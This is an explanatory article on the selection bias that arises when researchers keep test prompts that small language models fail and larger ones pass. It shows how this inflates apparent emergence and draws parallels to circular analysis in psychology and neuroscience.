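# Choosing test prompts that small language models fail and larger ones pass, and the selection bias this brings to studies of emergence

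## Model size, emergence and why researchers look for separating prompts

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, the text a user supplies, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and builds an answer one token at a time. Developers make such models in many sizes, and larger ones generally do better on tests. Researchers who want to know what larger models can do that smaller ones can't sometimes start by giving a pool of prompts to a small model and a mid-size model. They keep the separating prompts, which are those the small model fails and the mid-size model passes. These prompts look like evidence for emergence, the reported pattern in which an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

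Separating prompts can show a gap between two models even when neither has the ability being tested. Suppose two models both guess at random on a hundred yes-or-no questions. On about twenty-five of them, the first model will happen to be wrong and the second right. A researcher who keeps only those twenty-five has a test on which the first model scores zero and the second gets full marks, though neither knows any of the answers. If both models guess again on the same twenty-five questions, each will get about half right. Real models do more than guess, and luck may account for only a small part of a set of separating prompts. But some of this happens whenever researchers use the same answers to choose the prompts and to measure the difference between the models. Statisticians call this error selection bias because the distortion comes from how the sample was chosen.

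### Size and model families

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The main alternative is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training took (counted in FLOPs). The two mostly rise together, and in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) got curves of similar shape with either measure on the horizontal axis. However, models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in size, as Chinchilla and Gopher did. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

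"Small" and "mid-size" are relative labels, and models from different developers also differ in training data and recipe, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of size. Researchers therefore prefer a family, meaning several models of different sizes trained the same way. The standard research example is Pythia, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced models in eight sizes, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and 1.0, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. All were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, and the team published 154 checkpoints for each, which are snapshots of the model saved during training. The suite has since grown to ten sizes, starting at 14 million. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs for each of the five sizes up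 to 410 million. These runs differ only in their training seed, which fixes the random starting values and the make-up of the training batches. Researchers can use them to check whether a difference between two sizes is larger than the difference between two runs of one size.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of the internal circuits behind one task, used five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, partly because the analysis required counting how often each token occurs in the training text, which is public for Pythia. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the test items right. The 70-million-parameter model got between 30 and 67% right, and several of its other measurements differed from those of the larger models.

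Even in a family as tidy as Pythia, the models differ in more than parameter count. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion one has 16. The parameter count also depends on what is included. Of the smallest original model's 70 million parameters, only 19 million lie outside the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and Biderman and colleagues recommend using the smaller figure for most analyses. The step from "70M" to "160M" is a factor of 2.3 with the tables included and 4.5 without them. Pythia is also weak by current standards, so findings about what its 1-billion model can do and its 160-million model cannot don't automatically apply to large commercial systems.

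### Scores, guessing and repeated answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Whether an accuracy is low depends on the question format. MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects, has four options per question, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%. CommonsenseQA has five options, so guessing gives 20%. When a model must write out a number or a name, guessing gives an accuracy close to zero.

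The chance level matters when searching for separating prompts. On four of the harder tasks van der Wal and colleagues tried, including the reasoning tests LogiQA and WinoGrande, all the Pythia models up to 410 million parameters did no better than chance. A search for separating prompts on those tasks would still find many, for the same reason that the two guessers above produced twenty-five.

"Selection bias" has a second meaning in research on multiple-choice questions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, use the term for a model's preference for certain answer letters. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Llama model 1,000 MMLU questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the four letters, and it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The selection bias in a set of separating prompts comes instead from the researcher's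 choice of questions, and it would arise even if the models had no preference for any letter.

Whether a model passes a prompt also depends on how researchers turn its probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the answer can change between runs. A researcher who samples many answers to one prompt can estimate the model's solve rate on it, the probability that it answers correctly. Greedy decoding reduces that probability to a pass or a fail. If the right token has a probability of 49% in one model and 51% in another, and a single wrong token takes the rest, the first model fails under greedy decoding and the second passes. Twenty samples from each would show that the models are practically the same.

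Greedy answers can also change with numerical precision, the number of digits the hardware keeps in each calculation. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that halving the precision changed about one verdict in ten in greedy runs.

### The definition of emergence

Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the most used definition in the current literature. Emergent abilities are usually also described as sharp and unpredictable. An ability is sharp if performance stays near the guessing level up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it. It is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen the climb by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Either property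 could occur without the other, since researchers could correctly forecast the size of a sharp rise or fail to foresee a gradual one.

Short arithmetic problems are the standard example. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on them across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. The threshold is therefore not a fixed property of the ability, and Wei and colleagues point out that better training data, for instance, may lower it. An ability described as absent may also be absent only up to the largest size tried so far. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which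 has the same general kind of design, later scored above chance at 540 billion.

Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unknown which of them reflect a real change inside the model.

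A separating prompt fits the definition of emergence on a small scale, since the smaller model fails it and the larger one passes. But Wei and colleagues used average scores over whole tasks, where luck on individual questions largely cancels out. With a single prompt there are no other questions to average over, so a model may pass or fail by luck.

### What separating prompts are good for

Looking for such prompts is still reasonable, because many benchmark questions can't tell two models apart. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave 406 questions on Indian financial regulation to twelve models, ranging from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 148 of the questions, more than a third, the models either all passed or all failed.

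The share can be higher still. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected twenty answers per question from each of six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They ordered the models by overall score on each benchmark and looked for the point in that order where the models went from failing each question to passing it. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of the items had no such point because their fitted success rate was flat from the weakest model to the strongest.

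Questions that every model passes or every model fails can't show which model is better, but they reduce the measured gap between models. Removing Pall's 148 questions of this kind widens the gap between two of his models from five points to nearly eight, with no change in either model.

Researchers also look for separating prompts to save money. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work for one specialised processor) to run a single model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Its method keeps only the questions on which a set of reference models disagree most. On MMLU, this cut the cost of evaluation by 99.3% and still estimated a model's full score to within about one percentage point. In *DualEval* (2026), the most informative tenth of the questions ranked 18 models in nearly the same order as the full set (a rank correlation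 of at least 0.95).

These results don't fully justify testing on separating prompts alone. Rubinstein and colleagues use a second, simple program to estimate a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to the chosen questions, rather than treating its score on those questions as its overall score. They train this program on reference models whose full results they already have. The new model also played no part in choosing the questions. *DualEval*'s result concerns the order of the models, which can stay the same even when the selection distorts every gap between them.

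Separating prompts are most needed in the study of mechanisms. To find out what inside a network produces a behaviour, a researcher needs a case where the behaviour is present and a closely matched case where it is absent. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues built such pairs from the Pythia checkpoints in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). One of their prompts is a number sequence that starts to repeat, and the model passes if its most likely next token is the right number. For each training run, they compared the first checkpoint that passes with the one just before it, which fails.

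They then copied attention patterns (the weights that govern how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Copying them for the 16 most influential attention heads recovered most of the missing performance. One prompt is enough to support a claim about what changed in the network between two nearby checkpoints, because the intervention tests that claim directly, but it is not enough to support a claim about how much better large models are at repetition in general. In the same experiments, some runs of the smallest models never learned the task while others of identical size did, so one small model's failure is not enough to show that its size is the cause.

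Sometimes a feature of a model's internal activity is present at one size and absent at another. Aamir and Bin Adil studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They used eight models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested each only on questions it had first answered correctly. In each model's internal activity, they looked for a direction, a single pattern of activity, that distinguishes giving way from holding firm. They found one good enough to use in the models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 3 billion or fewer.

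"Good enough" meant a score of at least 0.70, a threshold set in advance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.778, and removing the direction reduced its rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter model only just passed, at 0.710, and removing the direction had no detectable effect. Calling a direction "present" may mean very little when the score is near the threshold, and the same applies to a prompt that a model only just passes.

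*Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) comes closest to a straightforward use of separating prompts. To find out what larger models do differently when they reason, Lin and Huang ran two pairs of models, Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion, ten times each on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. They kept the questions on which the larger model's solve rate was higher by at least 0.6, which left 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. Another model then compared the written reasoning on those questions and listed what the larger model had done better. The recurring difference was that the larger models worked out a problem's constraints early and used them to rule out wrong paths.

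This is a sensible way to find material to read, and running each question ten times reduces the effect of chance. But the comparison is one-sided. The comparing model was told which answer was correct and asked why the model that gave it had succeeded, and the set left out questions on which the smaller model did better. Perhaps the smaller models' answers to those questions would also follow the constraints.

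The kept questions also don't show how large the bigger model's advantage is overall. Across all the benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 65.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model 59.4%, a difference of 6.4 points. On the 115 kept questions, the difference is at least 60 points because that was the condition for keeping them. Lin and Huang measure the overall advantage on the full benchmarks and use the kept questions only to look for reasons for it.

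## The selection rule and the score gap it creates

Any rule for choosing prompts that small models fail and larger ones pass determines part of the score gap before anyone measures it, as Lin and Huang's threshold of 0.6 did, and the simplest version of the rule determines the entire gap.

### The four outcomes

That version needs a pool of prompts, a small model, a mid-size model and a rule for marking answers right or wrong. The rule may require the correct option letter, a number that matches exactly or code that passes a set of tests. Each model answers every prompt once, and each prompt falls into one of four cells, depending on which models, if any, got it right.

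| | Mid-size model passes | Mid-size model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small model passes | both pass | reverse prompt |
| Small model fails | separating prompt | both fail |

The researcher keeps only the separating prompts, which the small model failed and the mid-size model passed. On the answers used to select them, the small model therefore scores 0% and the mid-size model scores 100%. Any two models would get these scores on any pool that contained a separating prompt, so the 100-point gap does not measure how far apart the models are. To measure that, the researcher has to ask the kept prompts again and score only the new answers.

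The discarded cells help measure the gap between the models over the whole pool. The mid-size model passes the both-pass prompts and the separating ones, while the small model passes the both-pass prompts and the reverse ones. The difference between their totals is therefore the number of separating prompts minus the number of reverse prompts. If a search through 1,000 prompts finds 250 separating prompts and 240 reverse ones, the mid-size model is ahead by ten prompts, or one percentage point. A paper that reported only the 250 separating prompts would make the mid-size model's lead look much larger.

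### Expected scores on new answers

Let p be the small model's solve rate on a prompt and q the mid-size model's. Assume answers are independent, meaning that a lucky answer from one model makes luck no more likely for the other model or for its own next try. The chance that the small model fails the prompt and the mid-size model passes it is (1 − p)q.

Suppose the small model solves a certain prompt 20% of the time and the mid-size model solves it 70% of the time. The prompt is kept if the small model fails and the mid-size model passes, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Its recorded gap is then 100 points. On new answers the expected gap is only 50 points, because the models' chances of solving the prompt are still 20% and 70%. The recorded gap is larger because the rule keeps the prompt only when the small model does worse than its average and the mid-size model does better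 than its own.

For a whole pool, the same reasoning applies to every prompt, and Σ stands for the sum over all of them. The expected number of kept prompts is Σ(1 − p)q. The expected scores on re-measurement are:

- small model: Σp(1 − p)q ÷ Σ(1 − p)q
- mid-size model: Σq²(1 − p) ÷ Σ(1 − p)q

The numerator of each fraction is the expected number of kept prompts that the model passes on its new try. For each prompt, it multiplies the chance of keeping the prompt, (1 − p)q, by the model's chance of passing it on the new try, then adds up the results. These fractions are ratios of expected counts, but they differ negligibly from the expected scores when a few hundred prompts are kept. Subtracting the small model's score from the mid-size model's gives the expected gap on new answers, Σ(1 − p)q(q − p) ÷ Σ(1 − p)q. This is the average of the true differences q − p, weighted by each prompt's chance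 of selection. It reaches 100 points only if the small model never solves any of the kept prompts and the mid-size model always solves all of them.

At the other extreme, the two models are equally good, like the two guessers on yes-or-no questions. If both have a solve rate of 0.5 on each of 1,000 prompts, about 250 prompts fall into each cell. On the roughly 250 prompts that the small model fails and the larger one passes, the score gap is 100 points on the answers used to select them and averages zero on new answers.

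Real pools are more likely to mix easy prompts, uncertain ones and ones where the models truly differ in ability. Suppose both models always solve 300 of the prompts, each has an independent 50% chance of solving each of another 600, and the mid-size model always solves the last 100 while the small model never does. The expected counts are as follows.

| Prompts | Both pass | Both fail | Separating | Reverse |
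|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 that both always solve | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 coin tosses | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 that only the mid-size model solves | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole pool | 450 | 150 | 250 | 150 |

The researcher keeps 250 prompts, but only 100 of them reflect a difference between the models. The other 150 are coin tosses for both. When the models answer these prompts again, the small model passes 75 of the coin tosses and none of the other 100 prompts, a score of 30%. The mid-size model passes 75 coin tosses and all of the other 100, a score of 70%. The gap falls from 100 percentage points to 40. In the whole pool of 1,000 prompts, the small model passes 600 and the mid-size model 700, a gap of 10 points.

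The drop from 100 to 40 points corrects an error, since the missing 60 points came from luck in the answers used for selection. The 40-point gap is larger than the pool's 10-point gap because the kept set contains all of the prompts that truly separate the models and none of the 300 easy ones. Forty points is accurate for the kept set, and a researcher can fairly report it as that. It misleads only if a reader takes it for the gap on the kind of task that the pool represents.

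The 150 reverse prompts can be used to estimate the noise without collecting new answers. No prompt in this pool is easier for the small model, so all 150 are due to luck. Luck is equally likely to produce either result, so about 150 of the 250 separating prompts must also be due to luck, and subtracting them leaves the 100 real ones. In general, a prompt lands in the reverse cell with probability p(1 − q) and in the separating cell with probability (1 − p)q. The difference is (1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = q − p, so luck that affects both models equally cancels out.

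The subtraction estimates the number of real separating prompts but doesn't identify them. With 600 coin tosses, repeating the experiment would usually give a difference between 65 and 135. The subtraction also assumes that there are no prompts that only the small model can solve. If 40 of the 300 easy prompts were of that kind, there would be 190 reverse prompts and the subtraction would give 60. That would be the correct difference in total passes, but it would undercount the 100 prompts that only the mid-size model can solve.

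If a small model and a larger one guess independently at random on a four-option question, the small one is wrong and the larger one is right with probability 0.75 × 0.25, or 18.75%. A pool of 1,000 such questions would therefore yield about 188 separating prompts, along with about 188 questions that only the small model gets right. If both models guessed again on the separating prompts, each would score about 25%.

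Models don't always guess afresh, though. A model that doesn't know the answer will usually still rate one option slightly above the others, and greedy decoding picks that option each time. Asking the same 188 questions again would then reproduce most or all of the 100-point gap, which would look like confirmation. Here the luck comes from which option happened to be correct. Shuffling the options will reveal whether the mid-size model was right because it leans towards the letter B, but only a different question about the same fact will reveal whether it was right because it leans towards long answers.

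A solve rate therefore means little until the researcher specifies what varies between tries, which could be the random draw of tokens, the order of the options, the wording or the training seed. Greedy decoding removes only the random draw. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the remaining changes in one model's greedy verdicts to how servers batch requests.

### Other versions of the rule

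Collecting several answers per prompt can reduce the effect of luck, but how much depends on where the researcher sets the cut-offs. If each model answers each prompt eight times and passes when at least half of the answers are right, two models with a solve rate of 0.5 will still produce about 231 separating prompts per 1,000, compared with 250 for single answers. With 128 answers each, the number is about 249.

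A model is about equally likely to pass or fail a prompt when its solve rate equals the cut-off, however many answers the researcher collects. More answers only narrow the range of solve rates around the cut-off where chance largely decides the result. If both models have a solve rate of 0.4, collecting one answer per prompt from each model produces 240 separating prompts per 1,000, while collecting 128 produces fewer than 20.

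Leaving a gap between the cut-offs for failing and passing works much better. Xu and colleagues did this in their study of models that train on their own answers, which compares a model before and after training. They took 128 answers per problem and recorded a change only if the solve rate crossed a band from 0.41 to 0.59. A problem that landed inside the band kept its previous status. The band extends two standard errors on each side of 0.5, so it widens as the number of answers falls. With eight answers, the band would run from about 0.15 to 0.85, so a model would need at most one right answer to fail a prompt and at least seven to pass it.

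If two models each solved every prompt half the time, this stricter rule would keep about one prompt in 1,000. It would also discard many prompts on which the models really differ. If the small model solves a prompt 20% of the time and the mid-size model 80%, the rule keeps that prompt only about a quarter of the time.

Another option is to set a minimum difference between the two estimated solve rates, such as Lin and Huang's 0.6 with ten answers from each model. Two models that both have a solve rate of 0.5 would meet that condition on about 0.6% of prompts, so the rule rarely keeps prompts on which the models do equally well. A bigger problem is that it exaggerates real differences. On a prompt where the solve rates are 0.3 and 0.7, the true difference is 40 points, but ten answers from each model will show a difference of 60 or more about 24% of the time. Whenever the rule keeps such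 a prompt, the measured difference is at least 20 points too high.

Some researchers select prompts that the weaker model fails every time and the stronger one solves at least once, reasoning that a single success shows that a model can solve the problem. But this rule can also select prompts when the two models are identical. If both have solve rate p on a prompt and give k answers each, the rule selects it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ). This probability peaks at one quarter, when the chance of k straight failures is one half. With eight answers, that happens at a solve rate of about 8%, and with 128 answers at about 0.5%. Sampling more answers therefore shifts the selections due to chance to harder prompts but doesn't eliminate them. When Xu and colleagues gave an unchanged model two sets of 128 tries at each competition mathematics problem, the second set solved 7 of the 25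 problems that the first had never solved.

A researcher can also replace each single model with a group, and either compare the groups' average solve rates or count how many members of a group pass. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied rules that count passes, in which a panel of models answers a pool of questions and the benchmark keeps those that few members solve. To see the effect of a model's own vote, Li compared the questions kept when the model was on the panel with those kept when an outside model replaced it.

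The two sets can differ only on questions where the other members' votes don't settle whether the question is kept and the two models disagree. Among those questions, the model's vote keeps the ones it failed and removes the ones it solved. Li proved that a model's own vote therefore can't raise its score on the kept set, provided the benchmark scores the same answers used for its vote.

The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, voting lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 points with 96. On MMLU, the drop was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. The rule with one small and one mid-size model is the extreme case, because either model's answer alone can decide whether a prompt is selected.

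Larger panels don't remove all of the bias, because related models tend to fail on the same questions. Li formed eight-model panels with four members from one model family and compared them with more mixed panels. Models from that family that hadn't voted scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, on the questions chosen by the less mixed panels. The effect is small, but it means that selection can disadvantage a model that took no part in it.

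Li's data also give a rough idea of how much of a selection effect depends on the exact prompt. Each BigCodeBench task comes in two formats. When the panel's answers in one format were used for the vote and Li scored its answers in the other, the penalty was 31–34% as large as when the same answers were used for both. The penalty would have disappeared if the failures had been pure luck, and most of it should have remained if they had reflected only how hard the task was for that model. Because the two formats share the same tasks, a new set of questions might give a different figure.

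Finally, a researcher with access to token probabilities can compare the probability each model gives the right answer instead of sampling. The rule might keep a prompt if the mid-size model's probability is at least 0.3 higher than the small model's. This would exclude prompts where the two probabilities are nearly equal but greedy decoding still passes one model and fails the other. If the answer is a single token, the comparison involves no sampling luck. For longer answers, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, and a correct answer in different words gets no credit.

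The score gap between the small and mid-size models depends on the prompt's wording and the training seed. For some prompts, a change of wording will determine whether the gap is large enough for selection. Keeping only prompts with large gaps therefore favours those whose wording happened to help the mid-size model or hurt the small one.

### What repeated failure proves

A run of failures on a separating prompt limits how high the small model's solve rate could be, but it doesn't show that the model "can't" solve the prompt, as descriptions of these prompts often say. A model with solve rate p fails n independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, n failures rule out only the solve rates for which this probability is below 5%. The highest remaining solve rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

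| Tries, all failed | Highest solve rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

A small model that has failed a prompt eight times may still have a solve rate of almost one in three. The most basic version of the selection rule requires only one failure by the small model and one success by the mid-size model. A single failure rules out almost no solve rates, and a single success is equally weak evidence, since the mid-size model's solve rate could be as low as 5%.

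For this reason, Xu and colleagues describe a problem that a model fails 128 times as unreached at that number of tries, rather than unsolvable. They pooled several runs of the same untrained model to get 1,408 answers to each of 60 competition problems. Only 10 problems had no correct answer, compared with 25 in the 128-try run.

The 95% figure also holds only for a prompt that the researcher picked before seeing any answers. In a large pool, the rule will select some prompts that the small model can sometimes solve but happened to fail every time. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 prompts that the model solves 30% of the time. The chance of eight failures in a row on any one of them is 0.7⁸, or about 5.8%, so about 58 of them will look as if the model never solves them. If the pool has few prompts that the model really can't solve, those 58 could make up most of what the researcher keeps.

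### Regression to the mean

The gap shrinks on new answers because of regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result on a noisy measurement tend to give a less extreme result when measured again. Although neither model has changed, the small model's score on separating prompts rises from zero because some of its failures were bad luck, and the mid-size model's score falls from 100% because some of its passes were good luck.

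*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience with the same structure. Researchers record how fast a population of neurons fires before and after an intervention and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their firing rate before the intervention, and those that started low appear to fire faster in response to it. Some of them started low only because of noise in the first recording, and would have moved back up without any intervention.

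When the selection uses a continuous measure such as the probability margin, a formula gives the expected size of the correction. In psychology, the reliability of a test score is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from true differences. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) gives it as ρ = σ²(T) ÷ (σ²(T) + σ²(E)), where T is the true score and E is the error.

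If both measurements are roughly normally distributed, the expected second measurement is the pool average plus ρ, the correlation between the two, times the first measurement's distance from that average. Suppose the mid-size model's margin averages 5 points over the pool, and half of the variance in margins between prompts comes from incidental wording, so that ρ is 0.5. Prompts with a 45-point margin in the original wording should then average 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 points in a new wording.

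The problem is minor when reliability is high. With a reliability of 0.95, the formula gives an average of 43 points for the same prompts, and a researcher could nearly ignore the correction. The problem is usually much worse for researchers who select on single right-or-wrong answers, because one answer is a very unreliable measure of a solve rate in the middle of the range.

### The same error in psychology and neuroscience

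Psychologists met this problem when they began to build tests by trying out many questions and keeping the best. Edward Cureton demonstrated it in a short 1950 paper, "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". He threw 85 numbered tags on a table once for each of 29 students, and counted each tag that landed with its number showing as a correct answer. He then kept the tags whose results agreed best with the students' course grades and computed each student's score on those tags alone. The scores correlated with the grades at 0.82, which would be excellent for a real test. New throws of the same tags would have been unrelated to the grades.

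The tags correspond closely to the 1,000 prompts on which both models have a solve rate of 0.5. In both cases, chance alone determines the outcomes, and the result looks impressive because the researcher scores the items on the same outcomes used to select them.

The general worry goes back to at least 1931, when Selmer Larson, quoted by De Rooij and colleagues, wrote that a correlation calculated from the data used to fit a prediction formula was likely to be "deceptively large" and would shrink on new data. De Rooij and colleagues also describe a symposium at the 1950 meeting of the Psychometric Society, with papers published the following year. Cureton explained there that the usual method of choosing the weights in such a formula "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data". Charles Mosier, another speaker, insisted that weights derived from one sample had to be tested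 on a separate one.

Choosing prompts is a cruder form of choosing weights, since each prompt gets a weight of either one or zero, so the advice to test again applies here too. That advice is still standard in test construction. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology*, a tutorial for psychologists who build tests, warns that the selected items may perform differently when participants take them again. It recommends a second, independent study with at least 200 people.

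Neuroscientists had the same argument decades later. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues popularised the term "circular analysis" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), for an analysis whose assumptions distort its results. They were mainly concerned with "double dipping", which is using the same data to select cases and then to analyse them. This is a particular risk with brain scans because a scan divides the brain into roughly 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers usually want to analyse only those relevant to their question.

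In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select the voxels that differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a simple program on half of the scanning runs and used it to predict, from the other half, which kind of object the person was seeing and which judgment they were making. Both predictions were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they put random numbers through the same procedure, the accuracy was about as high.

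Selecting the voxels with independent data brought accuracy on the random numbers down to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgment also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%. The judgment result had been an artefact, and the object result was real but overstated. Separating prompts can include both kinds of result, and the answers used to select them don't show on their own which prompts are which.

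The demonstration also shows that splitting the data after the selection doesn't help. The program trained and tested on separate runs, but the voxels had already been picked using both halves of the data. A researcher can make the same mistake with prompts by collecting two answers from each model, keeping the prompts that the small model fails and the larger one passes both times, and reporting the gap on the second answers alone. The gap will again be 100 points, because the second answers were part of the selection.

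In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested a comparison that the selection hadn't directly targeted. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels for a difference between A and D, then compared A with B. Although the true difference was zero, the comparison came out significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their measured activity in A. The same bias can affect comparisons with a third language model that took no part in selecting the prompts. If it is exactly as good as the mid-size model, it will tend to score lower on the kept prompts than the mid-size model did with the answers used to select them, and could look worse for that reason alone.

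Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this mistake in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and another 20 didn't give enough detail to tell. They didn't conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since a paper's argument may not depend on the distorted figure and the distortion may be small. Similar care is appropriate when judging papers that use separating prompts, since some, like Lin and Huang's, use them only to find examples to study.

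Others have since extended the warning beyond brain imaging. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, a reply to the debate in neuroscience, points out that researchers also select the stimuli and task settings that produce large effects. Test prompts are stimuli of this kind. Li applies the term "circular analysis" directly to language models, using it for the practice of scoring models on items chosen with those same models' outputs.

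## Reasons a small model fails a prompt other than its size

A small model's failure on a prompt is evidence about size only if other models of that size would fail it too. The failure may instead come from chance in sampling a single answer, the wording and format of the prompt, the training seed, or the settings of the training run. Asking the same model again averages out only the chance in sampling. With greedy decoding, a model can fail a prompt a hundred times in a row because of how the template lays out the options or because its training run turned out badly, and those failures would look like strong evidence that the model is too small.

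### Chance in a single answer

A researcher can measure this kind of chance by comparing a model with itself, since any difference is then accidental. Before training Qwen3-8B further, Xu and colleagues ran it twice on 200 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, taking one greedy answer per problem each time. On the second pass, the model solved six problems it had failed on the first and failed nine it had solved. If the first pass had come from a small model and the second from a mid-size one, a researcher would have counted six separating prompts and nine reverse ones. The verdict changed on 7.5% of problems in this comparison, and on 8.0% and 4.5% in two repeats of it.

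Most of these changes came from batching. Servers usually process several requests together, and the make-up of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its calculations, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Of the 200 verdicts, 16 changed between passes with 64 requests in progress at once, compared with 4 when requests were sent one at a time. Those 4 perhaps changed because the provider still batches single requests with other customers' requests.

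The rate of changed verdicts also depends on the pool of problems. Xu and colleagues built a second set of 1,163 problems, many of which the model solved about half the time. On this set, 18.9% of verdicts based on one greedy answer changed, compared with 0.8% of verdicts based on the solve rate over 128 answers. A researcher who adds problems of medium difficulty to find more prompts that separate the models will also find more that separate them only by accident.

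Sampling many answers helps less if a single correct answer counts as a pass. For example, the unchanged model solved 7 of 25 competition problems (from AIME, an American contest) only on its second set of tries, and in each case just one of its 128 answers was correct. The null rate in that comparison, meaning how often the pattern appears when nothing has changed, was therefore 28%. Across all 110 ordered pairs of the eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, the null rate was 17.6%, and it ranged from zero to 36.4% between pairs.

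Three runs of a method that trains the model on its own majority answers scored 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2% on the same measure, no better than an unchanged model might score. Runs that trained it on a stronger model's answers scored 54.5% to 66.7%, well above any of the unchanged model's scores.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one brought the null rate to zero in the first comparison, but the rate over all 110 pairs was 5.8%. It fell to 0.3% only when the rule required five correct answers. Xu and colleagues eventually replaced the threshold with a statistical test on each problem.

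A null rate is itself a noisy measurement. With only four evaluations of the unchanged model, the estimate for the two-answer rule could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used. It took nine evaluations to bring the estimate reliably within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven. A study of model size that runs its small model against itself once therefore gets only a rough estimate of how many of its separating prompts are accidents.

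### Wording and format

A model's repeated answers to one prompt all depend on the same wording, so they can agree with one another and still not represent its answers to other wordings. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models picked out important genes from a fixed table of experimental results. Two prompts with similar meanings led to different selections, though each gave very stable results when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference in selections may have been justified, but repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed that the wording mattered.

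Wording also affects results on standard benchmarks. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions when the researchers paraphrased them. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that, across eight models and three benchmarks, accuracy differed by an average of 74.7 percentage points between the worst and best valid phrasings of the same problems. A typical rewording would change accuracy by less.

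Using the best overall template throughout may not avoid the problem, because the best template often depends on the question. Sadrieh (2026) found this in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, after fine-tuning four models and testing them on eleven datasets with 5 to 15 templates each. For each dataset, Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst template overall with the same gap on individual questions. The two gaps would be equal if the same template were always best and the same one always worst. On average, the overall gap did not account for 54% of the variation on individual questions.

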